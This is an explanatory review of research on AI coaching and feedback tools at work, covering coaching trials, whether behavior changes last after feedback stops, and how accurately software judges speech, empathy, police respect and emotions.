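Twelve of the 37 managers in the chatbot group used the chatbot little or not at all, and four of them asked for a human coach instead. All but one of the 38 managers offered a human coach accepted. Chatbot use averaged 86 minutes in total (4.8 sessions of about 18 minutes each), although the researchers had asked for four hours.

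Low use may partly explain the poor result. When de Haan and colleagues left out the people who had not used their coaching, the chatbot's estimated effect on the first goal doubled to 0.42, though still not significant. But the 25 managers who kept using the chatbot may have been more determined to begin with. Time spent with the chatbot was also unrelated to success on either goal.

These managers used the chatbot little, even though they had volunteered for coaching and got regular reminders from the researchers. Managers whose company simply sends them a link to a similar chatbot would probably use it even less.

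### Who did the rating

Erik de Haan, the first author, studies coaching at a business school's coaching center, and most of the participants were his remote colleagues. According to the paper, they "respected his personal pleas" to fill in the questionnaires. Every manager completed every questionnaire, including those who had dropped out of the coaching, so the study avoided the common problem of missing data. But managers who received four hours of free coaching through a colleague may also have wanted to tell him that it worked.

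Managers in the chatbot group knew that others had been given something better. De Haan and colleagues doubt that disappointment explains the result, and cite an experiment by Barger with 81 students. Some students believed their coach was an AI, when it was really a human using an avatar and a disguised voice. They rated the coaching as highly as students who knew their coach was human. The experiment is useful evidence about the effect of believing a coach is an AI, but both groups had good conversations, and neither had to watch colleagues get something better.

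Nicky Terblanche, the second author, has a commercial interest in the chatbot. Any bias from that interest would have favored the product, which makes the disappointing result more credible.

Ratings by the managers' bosses could have settled some of these doubts. De Haan and colleagues had bosses rate how far the 81 participants who gave permission had succeeded on the same two goals. The paper does not compare these ratings between the three groups, so we cannot tell whether anyone else noticed a benefit from the human coaches. The bosses' ratings were also only weakly correlated with the participants' own (0.18 for the first goal and 0.29 for the second). Some goals are hard for a boss to observe, but a manager's report of success is clearly a poor guide to what other people see.

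### Why an earlier trial favored the chatbot

Four years earlier, a simpler chatbot seemed to do as well as human coaches. In *Comparing artificial intelligence and human coaching goal attainment efficacy*, Terblanche, Molyn, De Haan and colleagues (2022) reported two ten-month trials with students at a British business school. The first, in 2017–18, compared human coaching with no coaching, and the second, in 2019–20, compared Vici, a fully scripted Telegram chatbot, with no coaching.

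Students chose two goals, such as getting an overall mark of 75%, and regularly rated their success and how hard each goal was. Terblanche and colleagues multiplied the two ratings to get a score. After six months, students using the chatbot Vici averaged 39.4, compared with 34.6 for their control group (p = 0.048). Three months later, the averages were 41.1 and 35.0. Students with human coaches also averaged 41.1 at the end, but they had taken part in a different trial two years earlier, so this was not a randomized comparison of human and AI coaches. Both groups in the chatbot trial lost nearly half their members before the end.

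*People Managing People*, a trade publication, attributes the conflicting results to a difference in tasks. It says the 2022 chatbot did a narrow job well, while the 2026 trial gave a chatbot the open-ended work of a human coach. This is a sensible theory of what chatbots are good for, but it misdescribes the 2026 trial, whose chatbot also had the narrow job of helping people reach goals.

A better explanation is that the results hardly conflict. Students with Vici had an advantage of 4.8 points, or about 0.3 standard deviations, and later one of 6.1 points, or a little under 0.4. Both are well inside the margin of error around the 0.20 that de Haan and colleagues found for managers' first goals. The 2022 trial had about twice as many people in each group, which helped it detect a modest effect.

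Time probably mattered as well. After three months, students with Vici scored 33.0 and their control group 32.6, so a trial that ended then would have shown almost no difference. The managers had only about ten weeks between their first and last questionnaires. They may also have had less time or patience for a chatbot than the students did.

A newer trial supports the idea of a modest benefit. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné, 2026) randomly assigned 517 people to a career coach based on the language model Claude, a written questionnaire on similar topics, or no support. Two weeks later, people who had used the chatbot reported 0.33 standard deviations more progress toward their goals than those with no support, but not significantly more than those who had filled in the questionnaire. The chatbot did make people feel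 more accountable to someone, which the researchers think is its main advantage over the questionnaire.

An employer might therefore get much of the benefit by having managers write down their goals and answer good questions about them. The survey after each meeting in the Microsoft trial may have prompted reflection in the same way.

None of these trials measured leadership. A manager can report reaching a goal, such as finishing a strategy document, sleeping better or winning a promotion, without treating anyone differently.

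### Tools that judge what managers say

Feedback on a real or simulated conversation relates more directly to how managers lead, but the evidence for it is weaker. *How AI can coach us to improve how we communicate* (2026), from the Swiss business school IMD, describes how two of its professors had 167 executives coach one another on real career problems while a tool based on GPT-4 listened. Afterward, the coach could ask the tool whether they tended to dominate the conversation, or what they had missed.

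The professors had trained the tool on conversations classified by John Heron's framework, which sorts what a coach says into six types, such as giving advice, encouraging the other person to find their own answer, and challenging their assumptions. Having defined types lets an executive check the tool's feedback. If it reports that she mostly gave advice, she can ask for examples and judge whether they were advice.

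According to IMD, 55% of the feedback was both surprising and useful, while 10% of participants were irritated by feedback that clashed with their view of themselves or seemed irrelevant. These are the executives' own judgments, made soon after the conversation. There was no comparison group, and IMD does not report whether anyone coached differently the next time. The results give some reason to think executives will listen to such feedback, but they don't support IMD's conclusion that the tool can improve leadership.

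Feedback can also be surprising without being insightful. IMD describes an executive who considered another approach during a conversation but rejected it without mentioning it. The tool later suggested that approach, and IMD says it had detected an unexpressed choice. A simpler explanation is that the tool chooses from six types of response, so it will sometimes recommend the one the executive had in mind.

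Amazon has released figures for *Conversation Coach*, its system for rehearsing difficult talks aloud, which was used on a much larger scale. More than 40,000 Amazon managers used it over six months, mainly before annual reviews and often to prepare for talks with staff in the lowest performance tiers. But the median session lasted 135 seconds, and only 22% of users came back. Managers reached the end of the conversation in 36% of the sessions in which they began to practice, and they asked for feedback in 23% of those completed sessions. So only about 8% of practice sessions (0.36 × 0.23) led to feedback.

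The Amazon researchers also looked at the employees in the real conversations, which few studies of AI coaching do. Among employees whose performance rating had fallen, they compared those whose managers had rehearsed with similar employees whose managers had not. Job satisfaction differed by 4.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about 13 points.

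The main problem, which a larger sample would not have solved, is that managers chose whom to prepare for. Before the talks, employees whose managers rehearsed for them were already 10.9 points less positive about their career prospects than their teammates. The researchers adjusted for factors such as job level and previous rating, but could not adjust for everything a manager knows about a difficult relationship. Amazon could avoid this problem by randomly choosing which managers get early access to the system before a round of reviews, then surveying all the staff of both groups of managers.

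### When managers pass on the AI's feedback

The evidence for AI-drafted feedback to staff is stronger, but it concerns the staff's performance. Nan Jia, who also worked on the debt-collection trial, presented a randomized field experiment at the University of Hong Kong. According to Jia's summary in *From Overwhelmed to Empowered*, employees did better when managers passed on AI-generated feedback than when managers trained them without it. Jia attributes the gain to the quality of the AI's feedback but doesn't say how large the gain was.

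Employees made more use of the AI's feedback when it came from a "transformational" leader, one who builds relationships with staff and cares about their development. *AI can hurt worker morale when managers don’t have these specific skills*, an article by Jia in Fast Company Middle East, contrasts such leaders with "transactional" ones, who rely on rewards and penalties. The relationship with the manager mattered only when employees were unsure whether the feedback was any good, presumably because someone who can see that a suggestion is right doesn't need to trust the person who delivers it.

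USC Marshall's *New Dynamic Duo?* describes Jia's research in the customer service centers of financial technology firms. It reports that AI feedback passed on by managers with weak people skills worked about as well as AI feedback alone. If so, a company gains little by having such managers deliver the feedback.

The evidence for this finding about managers is weaker than the evidence for the overall benefit, because researchers can randomly assign AI feedback but not a manager's personality. Managers with good people skills may also be better at explaining the work, which could account for the result. The experiment also shows how leadership affects the use of AI feedback, not whether AI improves leadership. A manager who has better material to pass on may be more useful to staff without leading any differently.

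Jia advises managers to make AI-generated information part of their own feedback, so that staff see it as coming from them. Employees' reactions may also depend on how much of the feedback AI writes. In *Source matters, AI anxiety less so*, Marót, Palcsó and Szabó (2026) asked 192 Hungarian employees to imagine receiving a performance review. Everyone read the same text, but the researchers varied who they said had written it. Participants reacted worst when they believed AI had written all of it, much like the debt collectors who showed a disclosure effect. They reacted about as well when they believed a manager had written it and AI had polished it as when they believed the manager had written it alone.

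This suggests that managers should write the first draft themselves. But the gain in Jia's experiment came from the AI's analysis, so a manager who uses AI only to polish sentences would lose that gain. Managers could instead read the AI's analysis, check it against what they know, and then write the review. Marót and colleagues did not test that arrangement, and people may react differently to a real boss than to an imaginary one.

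### A larger comparison under way

De Vaan, Lobo and Srivastava at the University of California, Berkeley, have begun a trial that improves on the 2026 comparison in several ways. They plan to randomly assign about 200 people at a large financial firm to certified human coaches or a generative AI tool built for leadership development, according to their registration, *Human vs. AI Leadership Coaching* (2026). The coaching is due to run until March 2027. The main analysis will measure the effect of being offered one kind of coaching rather than the other.

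Participants will rate things like their confidence as leaders and how much they see themselves as leaders. They will also name ten words related to leadership, and the researchers will score how much the words differ in meaning. The researchers registered this as a behavioral measure, but it is closer to a test of how broadly people think about leadership than of how they lead. The most valuable outcome is probably job performance, which supervisors will rate from 1 to 5 before and after the coaching.

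With 100 people in each group, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.40 standard deviations, or about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. If human coaching raised confidence by 0.6 standard deviations and AI coaching by 0.2, the trial would probably detect the difference. If the true effects were 0.5 and 0.3, the trial would probably miss the difference, although human coaching would still be considerably better.

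The trial also has no group without coaching, so if the two groups have similar results, both kinds of coaching may have worked or neither may have. A company selling AI coaching could claim in either case that AI matched human coaches. De Vaan and colleagues are looking for a second firm, which would let them detect a difference of 0.28. But a second site with the same design would still not show whether either kind of coaching is better than none.

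### What a vendor's percentage leaves out

EZRA, the coaching arm of the staffing company Adecco, launched Loop in October, a product that combines human coaches with AI (EZRA, 2026). Its earlier marketing page, *World-class, measurable executive coaching at scale*, advertises an "82% increase in leader effectiveness", a precise figure that conveys little, and adds that managers had rated these leaders as very high performers.

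It isn't clear what rose by 82%. If 11 in every 100 leaders had the top rating before coaching and 20 had it afterward, that would be an 82% increase, but 80 would still lack it. EZRA does not give the starting figure, the number of leaders, the time between ratings or the results for similar leaders without coaching. The lack of a comparison group matters most, because companies often choose people for coaching whom they expect to promote, and those people's ratings might well have risen anyway. The figure also predates Loop, so it can't be evidence that adding AI helps.

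Other vendors publish figures on use. People Managing People reports that Valence counts more than a million conversations with its AI coach, Nadia, and that about a third of the staff at Experian, a credit-reporting company, use it. These figures show at most that people are willing to talk to an AI coach. Experian has made the coach part of its performance reviews, so its staff may not be using it by choice.

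### Nobody has asked the staff

None of these trials includes reports from a manager's staff on whether the manager has changed. De Haan and colleagues asked the managers' bosses instead, as will the researchers in the Berkeley trial. Bosses rarely see a manager's one-to-one meetings, so a boss who sees only the team's results might not notice that a manager has learned to interrupt less and explain more. A manager might also get a higher rating by becoming better at impressing superiors, without treating staff any better.

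Asking staff about their managers is practical. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Workers Should Evaluate Their Managers* describes an experiment without AI in which workers at a Chinese manufacturer rated their managers. Staff turnover fell and team productivity rose by 2.3%. Workers who joined after the experiment ended, and so had never rated anyone, described the managers who had taken part as more encouraging, empathetic and supportive than other managers. This is better evidence of a change in leadership than any study of an AI coach has produced.

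Researchers could also measure a manager's effect on a team's results. Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025), in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, repeatedly assigned leaders to random groups and recorded how well each group solved problems. Because the groups were random, a leader whose groups kept doing better than others probably helped them. Successful leaders asked more questions and took turns in conversation more often, and software can detect and comment on both habits.

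A trial could give half of its managers an AI coach that comments on those habits, then have all of them lead new groups without it. It could also collect ratings from the managers' own staff, who wouldn't need to know which managers had the coach. Those ratings could show whether a change that helps strangers solve a puzzle also helps the manager's own staff.

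## Do the changes last once the feedback stops?

Nobody yet knows whether AI feedback has a lasting effect on how people treat others, because most trials stopped measuring while the feedback was still running. Encouragingly, online instructors kept most of their gains for the few weeks that researchers followed them, and customer-support agents whose AI assistant broke down stayed more productive than they had been before they got it. But the support agents were getting AI assistance rather than feedback, and the researchers measured their productivity, not how they treated customers.

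### Three questions that need different trials

An employer may first want to know whether an effect lasts while employees are still using the tool. To find out, researchers have to measure behavior repeatedly, because an average over the whole trial can hide the fact that a large effect in the first month was gone by the fourth. They also have to keep a comparison group without the tool throughout.

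To test whether the changes last, researchers have to take the feedback away. Ideally, they would choose at random who loses it and keep recording everyone, including people who never had it. Suppose agents with feedback interrupt customers 6 times an hour and the control group interrupts them 10 times, so the effect is 4 fewer interruptions an hour. If, a month after the feedback stops, the former users interrupt 7 times an hour and the control group has fallen to 8, perhaps because calls have become less rushed, the remaining effect is only 1 fewer interruption an hour, a quarter of the original. Without the control group's new figure, the former users would seem to have kept most of their improvement.

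It also matters whether the scoring stops along with the feedback. Researchers could stop the messages but tell staff that software still scores every call, or they could announce that the scoring has ended too. If people slipped back only when told the scoring had ended, they had probably been responding to being watched.

Even if the tool stays on forever, people may not carry a change over to situations where they get no feedback. An agent may stop interrupting customers on recorded calls but keep interrupting colleagues in meetings. Whether changes carry over is the hardest of the three questions to answer, because situations without feedback usually aren't recorded either. Researchers would probably have to ask colleagues about the behavior, choosing colleagues who don't know which people got the feedback.

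Any effects that remain are also harder to detect. If half of an effect persists, detecting it takes about four times as many participants as detecting the original effect.

### How long the trials followed people

The table covers the main trials of feedback and coaching for which the timing is clear.

| Setting | How long it ran | Last measurement | Measured after it stopped? |
|---|---|---|---|
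| Meetings with the chatbot Emily (lab) | One conversation | The meeting right afterward | No, the goal stayed on the screen |
| European call center | About four months analyzed | Fourth month | No |
| Debt collection | One month | End of the month | Only staff attitudes |
| Programming course | Five weeks | Fifth class | No |
| Mentoring | Three to four months | End of the project | No |
| Aurora police | Six months analyzed | December 2023 | No |
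| Arizona police | Six months | End of the six months | No |
| Practice chats with an AI coach | About 20 minutes | Third chat | Only minutes later |
| Coaching for managers | Four weeks | About five weeks after the coaching | Yes, but only by the managers' own ratings |

The coaching trial is a weak exception. By the last questionnaire, the managers on the waiting list had received human coaching too, so no uncoached group was left for comparison. The chatbot had also shown no clear effect on managers' goals, so there was little that could last. In the earlier trial, students using a chatbot still rated their progress on personal goals higher than their control group did after about nine months, but they weren't rating how they treated other people.

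The programming course provides the most detailed evidence on how an effect changes over time. Demszky and colleagues estimated the effect separately for each week on instructors who opened their feedback because of a reminder. In week 2, these instructors built on students' ideas 0.62 more times an hour, which could easily be chance. The gain rose to 1.47 in week 3, then fell to 1.23 in week 4 and 1.13 in week 5. Only the week 3 figure is significant at the 5% level.

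The evidence for this apparent decline is weak. Each estimate has a margin of error of about ±1.3, far more than the difference between weeks. The control group also built on students' ideas less often as the course went on, so the gain as a share of the control group's average fell only slightly, from 16% in week 3 to 15% and then 14%.

Both groups took up students' ideas about 11 times an hour in the first class, before any feedback. By week 5, the control group's rate had fallen to 7.8, and the estimated gain from the feedback was too small to make up the difference. Instructors who read their feedback therefore also took up students' ideas less often than at the start, but their decline was slower. Perhaps the later classes left less time for discussion, or the instructors were tired.

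In week 3, instructors who had opened the feedback cut their share of the talking by about five percentage points, but the effect seemed to be gone by week 4. They may have made an effort they couldn't keep up, although one striking result among 16 weekly estimates could also be due to chance.

At the European call center, the estimated time saving grew over the months, but many of the agents were beginners who would have become faster anyway. The trainers had the AI's data throughout, so Fouarge and colleagues could not see what agents would do without it. The company gave the data to the last team in November 2023, so the comparison could not continue after that.

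These two studies show that the changes last over short gaps. The instructors got their feedback a few days after one class, and the researchers measured its effect in the next, when no AI was commenting. The call-center agents typically went two weeks between training sessions, and their improvements must have survived those gaps, or there would have been no improvement to measure. Nobody knows how users of a live display behave even an hour after it disappears.

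The practice chats covered an even shorter period. Kumar and colleagues scored the two chats that followed the first round of coaching, all within a session of about 20 minutes. Each chat involved a new partner with a new problem, so participants did carry the lesson from, say, a lost job to a bereavement. This transfer was limited, since every partner was an AI in the same chat window. They suggest that longer practice could produce "more durable gains", but they have not tested this.

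Participants earned about $4 each, so paying all 968 to return for another full session a month later, to test whether the changes lasted, would have cost only about $3,900.

### When an AI assistant stopped working

The closest thing to a test of removing AI feedback comes from a study of AI assistance. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023, final version 2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that sells business software. A tool based on the language model GPT-3 followed each chat and suggested replies, which agents could send, edit or ignore. Agents with the tool resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and those with less skill and experience resolved 30% more.

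Technical faults occasionally interrupted the suggestions, so agents had to write every reply themselves. During these outages, they remained more productive than they had been before they got the tool, which suggests that it had done more than supply good sentences. The difference was greatest among agents who had used the tool more and followed its suggestions more closely.

Agents' performance during outages suggests that they had learned something from the tool. Outages are a useful test because nobody chose when they happened. If agents could have switched the tool off themselves, they might have done so for easy chats and looked more capable without it than they were. It also makes sense that agents who had seen more good replies learned more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that low-skilled agents began to write more like high-skilled ones after the tool arrived, so this style of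 writing is plausibly part of what they learned.

The link between following suggestions and improving is less convincing, because agents decided how closely to follow the tool, and the diligent ones might have improved more for other reasons. Agents with two months' service and the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' service and no tool, so people clearly improve with time on the job. Comparing an agent's work during an outage with the same agent's work months earlier would therefore overstate the tool's effect. The staged rollout helps because researchers can compare agents who had the tool with agents who were still waiting for it.

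An outage is also a milder change than permanent removal, because agents had been reading the suggestions until shortly before and had good reason to expect them back. An agent who does well without them for an afternoon may still return to old habits over six months.

The result is encouraging for AI feedback, but the evidence is indirect because the tool never told agents what they had done well or badly. An agent who was about to type "That's not possible" and saw a better reply could learn from the contrast if she noticed it. Feedback identifies the problem, which might make the lesson easier to remember. People who get feedback also have to find the words themselves, so they lose less help when it stops. But the support agents saw examples in chat after chat, while many people who get feedback see a few lines a week.

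Another reason for caution is that the outcome is productivity, which in this study covers how fast agents dealt with chats, how many they handled and how many they resolved. An agent who remembers how to fix a billing error can stay fast during an outage without being any kinder to the customer. The tool helped most with fairly rare problems, which suggests that technical knowledge was an important part of the help it gave. Customers became more polite to agents who had the tool and asked for a manager less often, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues report these as effects of having access to the tool, not as changes that continued during outages.

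The experiment on tone by Hohenstein and colleagues suggests that the changes don't last, because negative suggested replies hardly affected the messages people wrote themselves. But those chats were too short for anyone to form a habit.

### Aurora stopped using the software

Aurora's police department could have provided a test of whether the changes last after the feedback stops. According to The Denver Post, the city let its one-year, $250,000 contract for Truleo's software end in March 2024, about three months after the period the researchers had analyzed. But there appear to be no published data on how officers spoke to the public after that, so we don't know whether the improvement lasted.

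The trial was not designed to test whether changes last once the feedback stops. *Evaluating Implementation & Impact of Automated Body-Camera Review on Officers' Professionalism*, the project description from its funder, Arnold Ventures, gives two aims: to test whether near-real-time feedback makes officers more professional, and to learn how the software works in practice in a city police department and a sheriff's office.

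It may still be possible to find out whether the changes lasted, because software can score old recordings. The European financial firm used its tool to score calls from before the rollout, which gave researchers a baseline. Someone could also score Aurora's footage from after March 2024 and compare officers who had received feedback with those who had not. This would work only if the department has kept the footage and the control group never got the software.

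The Arizona paper, *AI, body‐worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers*, calls for studies in other settings to test how durable its findings are. In an interview with Arnold Ventures, White described a two-year project that also included the Arizona Department of Public Safety, a large state agency where a longer follow-up might be possible.

### Why the effects might fade

People lose interest in feedback even while they can still get it. The mentors opened their feedback less often as their projects went on, and most of the Amazon managers who tried the rehearsal tool did not use it again. Truleo's co-founder told NPR that officers "devour this information" and compared them to athletes watching last night's game. That may be true of the first few weeks, but it is the impression of someone selling the product, and it isn't evidence of how officers respond in the second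 year.

A mentor may stop opening the report because they have learned to ask follow-up questions and no longer need it, so fewer logins don't necessarily mean that behavior is slipping. Demszky and colleagues counted instructors as having checked the feedback if they had opened it at least once, so their weekly figures mix regular readers with people who looked once and never returned. Researchers would have to follow the people who stopped looking to tell whether they had learned the skill or lost interest.

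Novelty also seems to matter less for assistance that appears on the screen without anyone asking for it. The support agents followed the tool's suggestions more closely over time.

Officers' sense of being reviewed is likely to fade faster than a skill they have learned. If they behave better because they expect someone to check their footage, canceling the software removes much of that expectation. An officer who explains a traffic stop only to earn an email of praise has no reason to continue when the emails end.

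While the software is running, it may not matter much to a driver whether the officer has had a "true change of heart", as Adams called it in the same NPR story, but it could matter a great deal after the contract ends. The instructors in the programming course had less reason to perform for others because their feedback was private.

Some lessons also go out of date. The European firm's products change constantly, and its agents have to keep relearning the rules. If faster calls came mainly from better knowledge of pensions, part of the gain would disappear when the rules next changed, even if agents forgot nothing. Habits such as letting customers finish their sentences should stay useful for longer.

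An employer can lose the benefit through turnover even if every worker keeps the improvement. Suppose a third of a call center's agents leave each year and new hires replace them. After a year, the company has lost a third of the gain unless the new hires get feedback too.

### Why they might last

The main reason for optimism is that practice may make the changes last, and the outages are the main evidence for this. Kumar and colleagues similarly suggest that supportive ways of speaking may become automatic over time. Small, specific changes seem most likely to last. A tutor who has swapped "any questions?" for "what questions do you have?" can use the new phrase in every session without thinking, whereas talking less takes effort each time. The instructors' results fit this, since they kept asking extra questions after their cut in talking ended at one week, but nobody has tested the idea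 directly.

Other people's reactions could also reward the new behavior and so sustain it after the feedback stops. A teacher who asks "How do you know that?" may get a more interesting answer, and an officer who explains a stop may face a calmer driver. The trial with volunteer tutors offers some support for this, because learners whose tutors got feedback expressed more reasoning. But this can work only where people notice the response, and many of the benefits of treating others well are easy to miss, such as a complaint that nobody makes or a colleague who decides not to quit.

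The most direct evidence that feedback can have a lasting effect on how people treat others comes from the Chinese manufacturer, where workers, not an AI, rated their managers. People who joined after the ratings ended still described the rated managers more warmly. But the feedback came from people the managers worked with every day, and the managers may have cared more about it than they would about a score from an AI.

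## How accurate are machine judgments of social behavior?

Software can usually measure speaking time well when each person has a separate audio channel, and language models identify questions and unsolicited advice about as consistently as human experts do. The models are less reliable at judging whether a remark was respectful or dismissive, and there is little evidence that any system can tell what someone felt. Many of the trials used software to measure whether people had changed, so its accuracy affects how far to trust their results as well as the feedback.

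The accuracy of a machine's judgment is easier to establish for some kinds of behavior than for others. Anyone with a recording and a stopwatch can check speaking time, and two people reading a transcript will usually agree on whether it contains a question. Whether a remark was respectful depends on who is judging, so researchers usually treat the typical opinion of a few raters as correct. Only the person concerned can report what they felt, and they may not know or may not want to say.

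### Who spoke, and what they said

Researchers check the software's transcript against one that a person has typed carefully. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and invented words divided by the number of words spoken. If an agent says "I can look into that for you" and the software writes "can't" instead of "can", the error rate is one word in seven, or 14%, but the sentence means the opposite.

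Speech recognition software transcribes some speakers less accurately than others. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala and Fosler-Lussier (2026) found that even the fairest of the competitive systems had an error rate 2.28 times as high for the worst-served ethnic group as for the best-served. When one version of Whisper, a widely used system, transcribed Indian-accented speech, it added invented words equal to almost 10% of the number actually spoken. Software that rates politeness from such a transcript is partly rating words the speaker never said.

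Newer models may narrow the gap. In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), two models that process speech directly had error rates between 5.8% and 9.1% for all six accents tested. But the speech was computer-generated and probably clearer than a call from a busy office.

Transcription errors can turn into criticism of how someone communicates. The American Civil Liberties Union's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), filed for a Deaf Pawnee woman who worked at the software company Intuit, alleges that Intuit's software mistranscribed her accented speech on customer calls and wrongly reported that she was departing from the script. Intuit then moved her to text chats, although customers had praised her on the phone.

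She later applied for a promotion and had to record an interview on HireVue, a platform that can transcribe and score answers. Intuit rejected her and gave her feedback that included advice to "practice active listening." Intuit denies the allegations, according to the American Society of Employers. The complaint doesn't establish that software produced the advice. Someone could easily have checked the alleged error about the script by listening to the calls.

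Crediting words to the right speaker is also difficult in noisy places. In *Multi-Modal Analysis of Body-Worn Camera Recordings*, a report funded by the US National Institute of Justice, Dolly, Hansen and colleagues (2026) call it "still an open problem" for police footage, which may include several people and passing traffic. Call-center software has a milder version of the problem. According to Genesys' *Understand agent empathy analysis*, the company's software leaves out any part of a call in which two or more agents talk to the customer, because it can't tell which agent did what.

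### Empathy and the limits of agreement

Researchers often measure agreement between raters with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Suppose two supervisors each call 90% of remarks respectful, and they give the same answer for 90% of remarks. They would agree on 82% even if each assigned ratings at random at that rate (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Their kappa is therefore only (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

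People rate the same behavior differently, which limits what "accurate" can mean. If two supervisors agree on 90% of ratings but a model matches one of them on 97%, the model has partly learned that supervisor's taste.

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had three experts, several language models and a group of online workers rate 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another tried to help. One of the four sets of questions they used covers the same six behaviors as their later trial of practice chats. The table shows kappa for those six behaviors in 50 conversations, weighted to penalize large disagreements more than small ones. The model is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

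| Behavior | Experts with one another | Model with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Giving unsolicited advice | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Turning the conversation to oneself | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Showing understanding | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Validating emotions | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 |

The experts agreed most about behaviors visible in the text, such as asking a question or giving advice. Gemini did well on those too, but its ratings hardly matched the experts' on who had dismissed someone's emotions, which may be what an employer most wants to know. In the later trial, GPT-4o's scores showed coached people becoming less dismissive. Unless GPT-4o is much better than Gemini at judging dismissiveness, that result deserves less weight than the finding that coached people asked more questions.

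Across all four sets of questions, the model's median kappa with the experts was 0.60, compared with 0.58 between pairs of experts. This difference doesn't show that the model is better than an expert, because Kumar and colleagues compared the model with the middle rating of the three experts, which is steadier than any one expert's rating, but compared the experts with one another individually.

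Experts can also be poor judges of how a message feels to its recipient. In one set of conversations, people who had asked for support rated how understood or cared for the reply made them feel. The experts' ratings barely agreed with theirs (median kappa of 0.11), while the online workers' ratings agreed more (0.33). Kumar and colleagues suspect that the recipients and the online workers were both being generous, which would make their ratings similar.

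One supporter in the study wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different." The experts considered this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone has. Only one of four online workers agreed. The others thought it validated emotions, showed understanding or encouraged the person to say more. Like these online workers, most people at work have no training in communication, so a model that matches experts may flag remarks that colleagues don't mind.

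### Respect on police footage

*Artificial intelligence in police research* tested whether software could reproduce human observers' findings from a randomized trial of de-escalation training for police in Virginia Beach. The observers had watched hundreds of body-camera clips and found that trained officers were more likely to try to start a personal conversation and less likely to repeat commands. The trained officers also seemed more empathetic, though that result was marginal. The researchers then ran the same footage through TrustStat, a program that rates officers on respect, calm, tone, clarity and rapport.

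TrustStat's ratings also suggested that the training had worked. The software rated trained officers higher for respect, calm and tone, but it found none of the three differences that the observers had found. Its ratings were only loosely related to theirs. Officers who repeated commands tended to get lower scores for respect (a correlation of −0.38), and more empathetic officers tended to get higher ones (0.22). These correlations mean that repeated commands account for about 14% of the variation in respect scores, and empathy for about 5%.

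The clarity score rose when officers gave more commands and fell when observers noted empathy, the opposite of the other scores. A department that coached officers to raise their clarity scores might therefore make them more curt.

TrustStat's scores also indicated that the training helped, but they are weaker evidence because Polis Solutions makes both the training and the software. Although the software had no information about who had been trained, Polis may have built the same idea of good policing into both products. The company declined to explain how TrustStat calculates its scores, citing trade secrets.

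Dolly and colleagues tested how well the TrustStat software judges procedural justice, or how fairly officers treat people during encounters. They asked 66 community members, police supervisors and academics to rate ten videos from Dallas for neutrality, respect, trust and participation (letting people give their side). The three groups' median scores ranged from 90.5 to 93.0, and TrustStat's was 89.5. None of the differences was significant, and the researchers concluded that the software's judgments were equivalent to people's.

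That conclusion is too strong. TrustStat's original scores ran from −0.02 to 0.26. The researchers stretched them to fit the range of the human scores before comparing the medians, which made similar medians more likely. Two sets of ratings can also have the same median but disagree about which officers behaved well. If people rate three videos 70, 90 and 110, and the software rates the same videos 110, 90 and 70, both medians are 90. With only ten videos, the lack of a significant difference is also weak evidence that none exists.

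People and software gave similar average scores to most individual videos, but differed on two that showed people in distress who said little. In one, officers found an intoxicated person lying on a sidewalk. The human groups gave the officer between 11.3 and 11.5 for participation, while TrustStat gave 17.2. The program looks for features such as greetings and questions, so it may have given credit for questions the person never answered.

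Ordinary police work would be a harder test because the researchers left out traffic stops, noisy recordings, use of force and people with heavy accents. TrustStat also judges all speech against standard American English. Several of the report's authors also work for Polis. Nobody asked the people in the videos how they felt the officers had treated them, which Dolly and colleagues acknowledge as an important limitation.

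### Reading feelings from faces and voices

Some products try to infer emotion from a smile, a scowl or a raised voice. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence on faces and concluded that facial movements are not reliable or specific enough to reveal what someone feels. A scowl would be a reliable sign of anger if angry people usually scowled, and a specific one if people who weren't angry rarely did.

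Barrett and colleagues cite an analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, in which people made the expected facial expression in only 19% of emotional episodes. The figure ranged from 15% to 25% depending on the emotion, so a system that relied on these expressions would miss most cases. Barrett and colleagues could not calculate how often the expressions are misleading, because most studies don't report how often people make them without feeling the matching emotion.

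Smiles don't reliably show happiness. In one study, only 8 of 55 judo fighters who had just won a match gave the kind of smile that supposedly shows real happiness, and all 8 were interacting with someone at the time. An employee who smiles throughout a meeting may be smiling out of politeness rather than enjoyment.

Culture also affects how people interpret faces. Many Americans associate wide eyes and a gasp with fear, but Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea see a threat. A tool that treats smiling or looking at the screen as a sign of interest could be especially likely to misjudge autistic employees, but none of the studies in this section compared a tool's errors for autistic and other staff.

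A more basic problem is that researchers have to decide whether a person is angry before they can test whether a scowl reveals it. Barrett and colleagues point out that what researchers call accuracy is often just agreement between two human judgments. Their review covers faces, but the same objection applies to voices. A model that matches listeners' labels has learned which voices sound angry to them.

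Newer models can take more context into account. A model that follows the conversation might work out that someone is scowling at a spreadsheet, not a colleague. This partly addresses the objection, since later research described in Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements–and neither can AI* found that the same face can express different emotions in different contexts. But extra context doesn't give researchers a better record of what the person felt, so they still can't reliably measure the improvement.

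### Why most flags can be wrong

A detector can be right most of the time and still be wrong in most of the cases it flags. Suppose 5% of remarks in an office are dismissive, and a detector classifies both dismissive and harmless remarks correctly 90% of the time. Of 1,000 remarks, 50 are dismissive, and the detector flags 45 of them. It also flags 10% of the 950 harmless remarks, or 95. Only 45 of its 140 flags, about 32%, are correct.

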